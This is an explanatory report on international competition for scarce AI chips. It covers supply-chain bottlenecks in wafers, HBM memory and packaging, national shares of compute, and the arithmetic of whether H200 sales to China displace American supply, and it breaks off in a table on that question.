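# Competition Between States for Scarce AI Chips and Its Effect on International Compute Agreements

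## What AI chips are, who makes them, and what "zero-sum" means

States, mainly the United States and China, are competing for AI chips, the processors that train and run modern AI systems, and for the factories and machines that produce them. A few companies in a few countries make nearly all of the chips, and demand exceeds supply. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. Over the same period, researchers have proposed that states agree to limit, share or monitor this hardware. The term "zero-sum" covers two different claims about chips, and many people rely on it when they assume that the shortage is an obstacle to any such agreement. Telling the two claims apart takes some knowledge of what the chips are, who makes them and who holds them.

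### What the chips do

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the model's next layer, which repeats the process. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, the multiplication of one grid of numbers by another, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. Most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than one that performs them in turn. Engineers first designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to compute many screen pixels at once, and the same parallel design suits AI. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium were designed for AI from the start. Here, "AI chip" means a data-centre processor for AI work, and "compute" means both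 the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the hardware that supplies it.

Training takes many chips because it repeats the calculation a huge number of times. The developer feeds the model a piece of text, measures how far off its prediction of the next word is, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. Colossus, a machine built by the company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, when it was the leading system in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Its hardware cost $7 billion, about $35,000 per chip, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. A job that takes 200,000 chips three months would take one chip 50,000 years, even if that chip had enough memory to hold the model.

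A company still needs chips after its model is ready. Running the finished model, called inference, takes less computing per answer than training, but the total grows with the number of users. Peake reports that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips. Developers also use compute for research experiments, artificial training data and later rounds of training, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

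Over the past decade, algorithms became more efficient, yet total spending on compute rose. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a model that cost roughly a tenth as much to train, and John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued soon afterwards that scarcity was pushing Chinese firms to innovate. IAPS replies that developers spend such savings on larger models and more users, and that if a shortage of compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips. That seems right about the past decade, but the pattern may not hold.

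### From design to data centre

Chip production begins with design, and the leading designers, Nvidia, AMD and Google, are all American. Nvidia owns no factories and depends on other companies to make its chips, as Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) points out. IAPS puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80–95%, while Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts its share of the world's total AI compute at just over 60%. The gap probably exists because Google has mostly kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented out time on them, so they add to the world's compute but don't appear in chip sales.

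A factory turns a chip design into a physical chip by printing the circuit pattern onto a thin silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The most important chip manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of leading-edge logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data) and manufactures Nvidia's and Google's designs. Samsung in South Korea also operates advanced plants.

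An AI chip's processor does thousands of multiplications at once and needs data delivered quickly, so each chip has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron, an American company that does much of its memory manufacturing in Taiwan and Japan. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one chip. TSMC's version of this step is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). *AI Chip Components*, by the research institute Epoch AI, treats CoWoS as one of three critical inputs, alongside logic wafers and HBM. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

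Finally, an operator installs the chips in servers, links the servers into a cluster and supplies power and cooling. Most of this happens in the United States. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025.

A country can "host" a stage of this chain because a firm has its headquarters there or because the work takes place there, and these are often different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which countries hold a position in each. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but only one of them involves production on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms are linked to one position, while Vietnam's territory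 hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to establish that a government controls the activity. Nvidia's chips, for example, are built from designs that Taiwan's government does not own, in plants that the American government does not run.

None of these governments can quickly expand the chip supply chain either. According to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production has become a binding constraint on the growth of compute in 2026, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

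### Rival goods and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if using it makes it unavailable to others at the same time, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A sandwich is both, while an unencrypted radio broadcast is neither, because an extra listener takes nothing from the others and the station cannot stop anyone from listening.

AI chips are rival, because a chip being used for one company's training run cannot be used for another's at the same time, and excludable, because their owners can stop others from using them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base their case for governing compute on the contrast between chips and the other ingredients of AI. They describe data, algorithms and trained models as "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods". Many laboratories can use the same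 published algorithm at once, and anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model without taking it away from the original owner. Companies try to keep weights and algorithms secret, which makes them partly excludable, but a single leak can end that exclusion permanently, while stealing a chip gives the thief only that chip.

Strictly speaking, users compete for time on a chip, since two companies can take turns and an idle chip can serve a second user without depriving the first. One buyer's purchase becomes another's loss only if the good is rival and its supply cannot expand in time. Sandwiches are rival because two people cannot eat the same one, but one person's lunch rarely deprives anyone else of theirs because the shop can make more.

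AI chips are a rival good, but some of what they produce is not. If a company spends three months training a model on a scarce cluster and then publishes the weights, people in every country can have the model, including those who were outbid for the chips. They still need chips to run it, so publication spreads the benefit of training much more widely than the ability to use the model.

### How the world's compute is divided

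According to the most widely quoted estimate, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The estimate is based on Epoch AI's 2025 data and measures the performance of large AI clusters by the country where they are located. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered 500 machines. It could not include clusters that had not been publicly identified, so a Federal Reserve note (2026) that used Epoch's data treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

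In October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate based on customs records, which are useful here because nearly every advanced AI chip has to leave Taiwan after packaging. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The difference between this figure and the earlier 75% does not mean that the American share is shrinking, because the earlier figure covers known clusters at a single date and the newer one covers deliveries over several years. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. The same article puts China's share at 18% by number of chips but about 10% by performance, because China relies more on weaker models.

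All other countries share the remaining 18% or so of compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share below 5% in 2025. They found no major publicly known cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or even South Korea, which is home to two of the three makers of HBM, an indispensable part of the chips.

These shares are all by location, which is only a rough guide to who benefits from a chip. Ownership is more concentrated than a list of countries suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute, across all locations, at the end of 2025. Chips can also be used from another country. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that Chinese firms rent about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad, a practice that a US rule of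 November 2026 is meant to curb.

Smuggling also makes China's compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute. The H100-equivalent is the usual unit for adding up different chips. Analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, which ignores differences in memory and software. The number of smuggled chips included in a customs-based count depends on what the shippers declared. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

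The estimates for China are closer to one another than they look, because much of the difference seems to depend on whether they count compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented machines, and claimed accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. That is about 16% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford's *AI Index*. At the time, ChinaTalk believed that Chinese firms rented more than a third of their compute abroad. Excluding that share lowers the figure to 11% or less, near Epoch AI's newer number. The arithmetic is rough, and the dates of the estimates do not match exactly.

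### Zero-sum, positive-sum and negative-sum

A situation is zero-sum if one side's gain equals the other side's loss, so that the two add up to zero. Suppose factories will make 100,000 chips this quarter, and countries A and B each expect 50,000. If A offers a higher price and gets 60,000, A gains 10,000 chips and B loses 10,000.

In a positive-sum situation, gains and losses add up to more than zero, so both sides can gain. Suppose A has 10,000 chips in a warehouse because it lacks the electricity to run them, while B has spare power. B rents the chips for a year for $200 million and uses them to do work worth $300 million after its other costs. A gains $200 million and B gains $100 million, for a sum of $300 million.

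In a negative-sum situation, the losses outweigh any gains. For example, if A's government forbids a sale to B, A's chipmaker loses $1 billion in profit and B's firms lose $3 billion in benefits, so the two countries together are $4 billion worse off.

Whether a transfer of chips is zero-sum depends on what one counts. If country A's firms earn twice as much from each chip as country B's firms would have, moving chips from B to A is zero-sum in chips but positive-sum in money. Shares are always zero-sum because they must add up to 100%, so tables of national shares are a poor guide to whether any country is losing compute. World AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to the Stanford HAI report. If the total only triples while a country's share falls from 15% to 10%, that country still ends up with twice as much compute as before.

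### Four kinds of compute agreement

A compute agreement is an accord between states about this hardware, and proposals fall into four kinds. Agreements to limit set a compute cap, which is the most compute that a state or a single training run may use. Agreements to share let countries with little compute obtain chips, or time on chips, that others hold. Agreements to monitor let the parties check, for instance through an international registry, where chips are and how they are used. Agreements to allocate jointly put some compute under common control, as in a research project that several states run together.

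Sastry and colleagues describe a mechanism for each of these, though they stress that they disagree about which would be desirable. They focus on hardware because inspectors can find and count it. A large cluster fills a building, draws as much power as a town, and has measurable computing power. Technical work on monitoring is under way for the purpose of catching smugglers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses ways to verify a chip's location, which American policymakers want for this purpose. A tool that one government develops to enforce its own export rules might later serve an agreement between several, provided the others trust it.

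### The market claim and the political claim

When people call AI chips zero-sum, they may mean that in the short term, before factories can expand, chips sold to one buyer are unavailable to others. Whether this is true depends on the supply of wafers and memory and on existing orders, so the answer can differ between chip models and from year to year. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examines whether making Nvidia's H200 for China would leave American customers with fewer chips.

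The political claim is that states can gain from chips only at one another's expense. El Correo Gallego's *Estados Unidos y China lideran la carrera por la IA* (2026) describes the story told in Washington and Silicon Valley in these terms, as a game that one either wins or loses. Evidence for this claim would have to come from what governments want and fear, not from data on factory output.

Either claim can hold without the other. American AI companies bid against each other for the same chips, but their rivalry is not generally taken to rule out a common safety standard. Two hostile governments could regard each other's data centres as a threat even if chips were plentiful. Unlike the market claim, the political claim can become true partly because people believe it. The writer Yi-Ling Liu, quoted in El Correo Gallego, warns that the story of an all-or-nothing race could become a self-fulfilling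 prophecy. If she is right, hostile behaviour over chips is weak evidence that scarcity forced it, since governments that merely expected a zero-sum contest would behave in much the same way.

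## Why the supply of AI chips cannot grow quickly

The market claim holds only until factories can expand, which takes years for AI chips. The delay varies widely between the three main inputs: advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging.

### Wafers

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, after a length, such as 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. A smaller number means that more transistors fit into the same area, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. In 2026 nearly every major family of AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin and Google's newest TPUs, moved to TSMC's 3 nm node at about the same time, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026).

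TSMC did not build enough capacity for the data-centre boom. The boom began in late 2022, but the company's annual capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. In November 2025 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand for 3 nm wafers was three times capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. It also expected the 3 nm lines to run above 100% of their capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because TSMC sends some production steps to its other plants.

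Wei's "three times" figure is based on what customers asked for. Buyers who expect to receive a third of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the real shortfall may well be smaller. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate by sending teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres and by looking at its customers' finances. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC's estimate of demand still exceeded supply, and that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

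The quickest way to get more 3 nm wafers is to convert older lines. TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes share 85–90% of their machines, and the company is moving 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to 3 nm production. But Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips are made on processes in the 5 nm family, so part of the added 3 nm output only replaces other AI chips.

Further growth in supply requires new factories. 박 notes that TSMC's capacity historically grew by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, but the company is now building on a larger scale. According to the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, Wei told investors in October that TSMC would build 13 advanced wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. He listed four plants for 3 nm wafers, the first of which should start production in the first half of 2027 and the last in 2028.

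### High-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack consists of 8 or 12 dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones, laptops and servers, connected by copper-filled channels that run vertically through the silicon. To make more HBM, a manufacturer must either divert wafers from its other memory products or build a new plant. Diverting wafers removes more standard DRAM than it adds in HBM, because HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity. SemiAnalysis thinks the ratio could approach four with HBM4, the newest generation. Assembly also limits output. One company, Hanmi, supplies nearly all the bonding machines that SK hynix uses to build its stacks, and IFP believes these machines limit SK hynix's output at least as much as the supply of DRAM wafers does.

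In October 2026, SK hynix said that customers were requesting more than twice the HBM it could supply (권 and 박, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, 2026). It also described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). That description includes deals still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

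Requests for memory, like requests for wafers, are a poor measure of real demand. In October 2025 OpenAI alone asked SK hynix for more than twice the world's HBM capacity, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Nobody could have filled such an order soon, so OpenAI was probably trying to secure priority for future supply.

Memory makers keep pushing back their forecasts of when the shortage will end. In October 2025, SK hynix expected HBM to stay in short supply through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). In July 2026, Samsung said the deficit would probably last through 2028, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*. By October 2026, SK hynix (2026) expected demand for memory as a whole to exceed supply through 2030, because the newest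 processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build.

These are sellers' forecasts, and a seller who is negotiating five-year contracts benefits if customers expect a long shortage. But Micron's production plans also suggest a long shortage. The company expects its supply to grow by only a little over 20% a year in 2027 and 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*. New factories may also add less memory than they once did. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) quotes SK hynix's managers, who told analysts that supply will not grow in proportion to the number of plants, because HBM takes more resources to make and finer processes no longer raise output as much as they used to.

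### Packaging

TSMC's CoWoS process places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon whose wiring connects them. The industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month, but AI chips are getting larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC now packages chips with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. The number of chips it can package therefore grows more slowly than its capacity in wafers.

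Even so, packaging has expanded much faster than the other two inputs. The Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES put CoWoS capacity at a little over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025, and expected more than 130,000 by the end of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The research firm TrendForce puts 2026 capacity lower, at about 106,000, and gives TSMC's target for 2027 as 227,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The two 2026 figures may not conflict, because TrendForce may be reporting an average for the year and DIGITIMES a year-end figure. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 over a year, the average for that year is 100,000.

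Wei still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). DIGITIMES estimates that TSMC's customers will need an average of about 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 (聯合新聞網, *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*). If TSMC raises its monthly capacity steadily from 130,000 to 227,000 wafers over that year, it will average about 179,000. On these rough numbers, supply would just about meet demand, with no room for delays.

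Delays are likely, because the companies that make packaging machines are short of capacity too. Tom's Hardware reports that delivery times, previously three to six months, are now as long as eight, while *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives at least seven to nine. By July 2026 TSMC's expected need for equipment had reached 1.9 times its original estimate. TSMC normally bargains hard with its suppliers, but this year it reportedly accepted existing prices to ensure the machines arrived on time. Blackwell chips also take three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, and Rubin chips could take seven times as long.

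DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of high-end AI chips in 2027, and Intel to package some of Amazon's Trainium chips using a rival process. Two specialist packaging firms, ASE and Amkor, will take over part of the work on server processors, which leaves TSMC more capacity for AI chips.

### The scarcest input sets the output

A chip that lacks its memory or its packaging is useless, so a surplus of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. The number of finished chips is the smallest of three numbers: the chips that the wafers allow, the chips that the HBM stacks allow and the chips that the packaging capacity allows. In symbols:

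N = min(W, H, P)

N is the number of finished chips. W is the number of good processor dies divided by the number each chip needs. H is the number of HBM stacks divided by the number each chip needs. P is the number of packaging wafers multiplied by the number of chips that fit on each.

Suppose a company makes a chip with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, the layout of Nvidia's Blackwell. The other figures in this example are invented. In one quarter, the company gets 10,000 processor wafers with 60 good dies on each, or 600,000 dies, enough for 300,000 chips. It also gets 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 chips, and 20,000 packaging wafers that hold 14 chips each, enough for 280,000. The HBM supply therefore limits the company to 250,000 finished chips.

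If TSMC supplies the company with another 2,000 processor wafers, W rises by 20%, from 300,000 to 360,000. The company still finishes only 250,000 chips because memory, the scarcest input, limits output, and the number of unused dies grows from 100,000 to 220,000. If the company gets 20% more memory instead, H rises to 300,000, but output rises by only 12%, to 280,000, because packaging becomes the limit.

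Designers can stretch a limited supply of HBM to some extent by using fewer memory dies per stack. If each stack in the example has 12 dies, the same dies could make 3 million stacks of 8 instead of 2 million stacks of 12. H would rise to 375,000, but each chip would have a third less memory. Some of SK hynix's large customers are doing this. According to 董, the company says that these customers want to build as many AI chips as possible from a limited amount of HBM, and that larger dies in the next generation will make up for much of the lost memory.

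It is hard to tell from suppliers' statements which input is scarcest in late 2026, because each supplier says its own product is the one in short supply. Manish Bhatia, Micron's chief operating officer, called memory "the chief constraint in AI", ahead of processor wafers and electric power, in an interview for The Business Times' *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. Customers' willingness to accept less memory in each chip is better evidence, and it supports him, since a company limited by wafers or packaging would have little reason to do so. But wafers and packaging must be nearly as scarce, because buyers try to order all three inputs in matching amounts.

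Finished chips also need electric power, so a site can run only as many as its power supply can support. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as at Colossus, a site with a 100-megawatt connection could run about 67,000 chips, and any more would sit unused. This does happen at particular sites, and Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, mentions bottlenecks in data-centre construction as one reason why investors expect AI spending to slow. For the industry as a whole, chips seem to be the tighter limit at the moment. TSMC's teams in the United States reported that the large cloud companies were well prepared on power, and SK hynix expects the power capacity that those companies have secured to more than double in 2027, though both firms sell chips and so have an interest in saying that power will be available.

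### Why suppliers build cautiously

A chip plant takes years to build and many more to pay for itself, and its owner has to commit the money before knowing what demand will be. If the AI boom ends before the plant has paid for itself, customers can stop ordering, but the manufacturer still has the plant. Maruccia recalls in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC was left with idle production lines and shrinking margins after the surge in technology spending during the pandemic.

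The fear was plausible in autumn 2026. SK hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year despite record profits, and the Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could fall up to $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if American technology companies cut back. The market analyst Zavier Wong said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that "chipmakers would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending.

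Suppliers respond by committing money in stages. SK hynix is bringing forward the construction of its factory buildings, but it will open the cleanrooms one part at a time and install machines only as demand appears. Micron is similarly shifting its capital spending toward buildings, from about a third in fiscal 2026 to nearly half in 2027. A company can leave a building empty at modest cost if demand weakens, and having it ready shortens the delay in expanding production if demand holds up.

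Manufacturers may limit expansion because shortages are very profitable, as well as because they fear a bust. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity this year and to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders, much of it from a one-off investment gain, so it has the money to build more. But a manufacturer that limits expansion risks losing customers to one that does not, and Wei told investors that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. In October TSMC raised its forecast of sales growth for 2026 to 44% but left its investment budget at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Machines are so scarce that it is hard to say how much of that restraint was a choice.

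### How suppliers ration

TSMC does not allocate its capacity by price alone. IFP reports that some customers have offered double the regular price for 3 nm wafers. Yet the increases TSMC was considering for 2027 were 5–10% for advanced wafers and up to 20% for CoWoS, with premiums that could bring the extra cost to 25% for customers who want more than their original allocation. Demand would almost certainly still exceed supply at those prices, so TSMC has to turn customers away. Around the start of 2026, it refused requests for more chips from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which orders TPUs on Google's behalf, according to Maruccia. Price plays a larger role in allocating memory, as SK hynix's margin suggests.

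Suppliers allocate much of their output years in advance. Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected output. SK hynix has long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years, and Samsung wants 60–70% of its future capacity under contract. Micron's first 26 agreements came with $32 billion in financial commitments, most of it in cash deposits that Micron will return later. Some of the agreements are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the agreed volume whether or not it accepts delivery.

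These terms move part of the risk of a bust from the manufacturer to the buyer, which should make the manufacturer more willing to build. They also discourage inflated orders, so the $32 billion is stronger evidence of demand than requests alone. Most of the output is already committed to other buyers, so a company or government that enters the market in 2027 may not be able to secure enough supply before the current contracts expire, even if it has the money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly seeking long-term memory contracts in October 2026, some of them through 2035.

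Buyers of phones, laptops and games consoles bear the rest of the adjustment. This is displacement, in which one group of customers loses chips because shared inputs went to another. Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new gaming GPUs for 2026, which would be the first year without one in almost three decades, and planned to cut production of some existing models by 30–40% to free memory for AI chips. SemiAnalysis calls the smartphone industry the "release valve" for 3 nm wafers, and calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers that now go into phones would make about 700,000 Rubin chips or 1.5 million TPUs. Memory makers have also moved DRAM wafers to HBM, and manufacturers of phones, PCs and consoles find it hard to avoid raising prices.

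### Months and years

The elasticity of supply measures how strongly production responds to price. It is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. In a hypothetical case where customers offer 100% more for wafers and TSMC produces 2% more, the elasticity is 0.02. The true value over a period of months is probably close to zero, because the machines are already running day and night and new ones take most of a year to arrive.

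Over three to five years supply is elastic, because high prices and long contracts pay for new plants. CoWoS capacity will have more than quadrupled in the two years to the end of 2026 if DIGITIMES is right. Wafers and memory take longer, as the start dates that 张, MarketBeat and Tom's Hardware give for new capacity show:

| New capacity | Product | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan (Taiwan) | 3 nm wafers | First half of 2027 |
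| Micron, Idaho and Tongluo (Taiwan) | Memory | Mid-2027 |
| TSMC, second Arizona plant | 3 nm wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, further Tainan plant | 3 nm wafers | First half of 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries, United States | Interposers for CoWoS | First half of 2028 |
| Micron, Japan and second Idaho plant | Memory | Mid-2028 |
| TSMC, second Japanese plant | 3 nm wafers | 2028 |

New factories take time to reach full output after they start production. Bhatia said that Micron's would need a few quarters to have a "meaningful impact on the market", so the first ones would have that effect in 2028.

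The world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year even though supply is nearly fixed, partly because each new generation of chips does more calculation per wafer and partly because AI has taken wafers from other products. The supply of wafers it can take this way is running out. Raising AI's share of 3 nm output from 60% to 86% gives AI 43% more wafers without new machines, but taking every remaining wafer from Apple and the other phone companies would then add only 16%. After that, growth has to come from better chips and new plants.

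Even if supply can expand in the long run, the shortage may continue because demand can grow just as fast. SK hynix expects the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by 40% a year until 2030, about twice the rate at which Micron expects to add supply. The first figure measures spending and the second measures memory, so the comparison is loose, but a gap of that size could keep chips scarce through several rounds of new factories. The shortage could also end sooner than the suppliers predict if the large American buyers cut their spending between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, when most of the plants in the table will open.

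## When a chip sold to one country is a chip lost to another

AI chips have taken wafers and memory away from phones and games consoles, and customers in one country can lose chips to customers in another in the same way. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 dates from 2024 and is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, and two older than Rubin. By January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times as many as Nvidia reportedly had in stock. The loss to American customers depends on whether Nvidia fills such an order from stock or from new production and, if from new production, on what the factory would otherwise have made.

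### Testing for displacement

In March 2026 IFP proposed a case-by-case test for whether new chip production for China displaces American supply. Under the test, it does if the Chinese and American orders share at least one input, that input is scarce, and manufacturers would otherwise have used it to make chips for American customers. IFP calls this "diversion", a word that in export control usually means smuggling.

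The H200 and the B200 use the same finished eight-die memory stacks, so each stack Nvidia puts into an H200 leaves one fewer for B200s. Nvidia can shift stacks between the two chips without any supplier changing its plans. IFP calls this "unit rivalry" and uses "capacity rivalry" for chips whose parts differ but are made on the same machines. For example, SK hynix and Micron make the memory dies for the H200 and for Rubin on the same production process, so a long run of H200s could eventually leave less memory for Rubin. A short run might not, because suppliers plan their product mix months ahead.

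There is little doubt that the inputs are scarce, but it is harder to establish what manufacturers would otherwise have made with them, since only the manufacturers know. IFP concludes from the strength of American demand that the inputs for new H200s would almost certainly have gone into chips for American customers. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and in March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and said the company would still "be short".

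The inputs used to make a chip already in a warehouse can't go into a different chip, so for existing stock IFP asks whether at least one American customer would buy the chip at the price offered to China. The public evidence that any would is weak. Recorded sales of the H200 and its predecessor, the H100, fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwell. Nvidia still had about 700,000 H200s in stock at that point, and unfilled orders for 3.6 million Blackwells.

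Yet the H200s already in data centres were fully booked, and the typical rent for one rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. A cloud company with space and power for only a limited number of new chips would probably rather wait for better ones than buy more H200s, even though it can easily rent out those it owns. A lower price might persuade it to buy them. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000 each, while online prices in the United States were $30,000–34,000. Some large American customers, however, could reportedly get them for $17,000–19,000, so the price offered to Chinese buyers may have been lower than what some Americans paid but higher than what others did.

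The test for existing stock is also very strict. If a single American company wanted a hundred H200s at $27,000 and could not get them, the test would be met, even with hundreds of thousands left in the warehouse. A positive result would show that some chips had been displaced, but not that the number was large enough to matter.

### How much compute the United States loses

An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight. If memory supply is fixed and limits production, making 100,000 H200s uses 600,000 stacks that could have gone into 75,000 B200s.

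To compare the two chips, one needs a measure of their power. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. On 8-bit numbers the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second and the B200 about 4,500 trillion. Their TPPs are therefore 15,832 and 36,000, and the exchange works out as follows:

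China's gain = 100,000 × 15,832 = 1.58 billion TPP

US loss = 75,000 × 36,000 = 2.70 billion TPP

US loss ÷ China's gain = 1.7

Each H200 sold to China thus deprives the United States of about 1.7 times that chip's computing power. The world loses 1.12 billion TPP, the equivalent of 31,000 B200s, because the older H200 gets less calculation out of each memory stack. IFP finds that the American loss is nearly twice China's gain if the displaced chips are AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and close to 2.6 times if they are Microsoft's Maia 200. Those comparisons are rougher because some of these chips use a different number format.

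The result depends on memory being the scarcest input, as it probably was in 2026. An H200 has one processor die, while a B200 has two of about the same size. If wafers were the scarcest input instead, 100,000 H200s would displace only 50,000 B200s, and the American loss would be 1.8 billion TPP, about 1.14 times China's gain.

The ratio of 1.7 also depends on measuring compute by TPP. Measured by memory, the exchange is exactly zero-sum, because the same 600,000 stacks go to one country or the other. Memory often limits speed when a company runs a large model for many users, so the ratio probably overstates the loss for that work.

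IFP describes American customers' B200s as delayed, and in principle the customers could catch up once factories have spare capacity. That may not happen until 2028 or later if the suppliers' forecasts are right, and by then a B200 will be worth much less than it is today.

### When supply is not completely fixed

IFP presents its figures as maximum losses, since they assume that nobody can produce any more memory. In practice some of the memory for China might come from extra production, or from customers outside the United States. IFP does not calculate a break-even point, but simple arithmetic on its figures gives one. If s is the share of the inputs that would otherwise have gone into B200s for American customers, then:

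US loss ÷ China's gain = 1.7 × s

The American loss exceeds China's gain only if s is greater than 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 59%. For an order of 100,000 H200s, the possibilities look like this:

| Share of inputs taken from US-bound B200s | B200s lost to US customers | US loss (billion TPP) | US loss ÷ China's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75,000 | 2.70 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 56,250 | 2.03 | 1.3 |
| 59% | 44,000 | 1.58 | 1.0 |
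| 25% | 18,750 | 0.68 | 0.4 |

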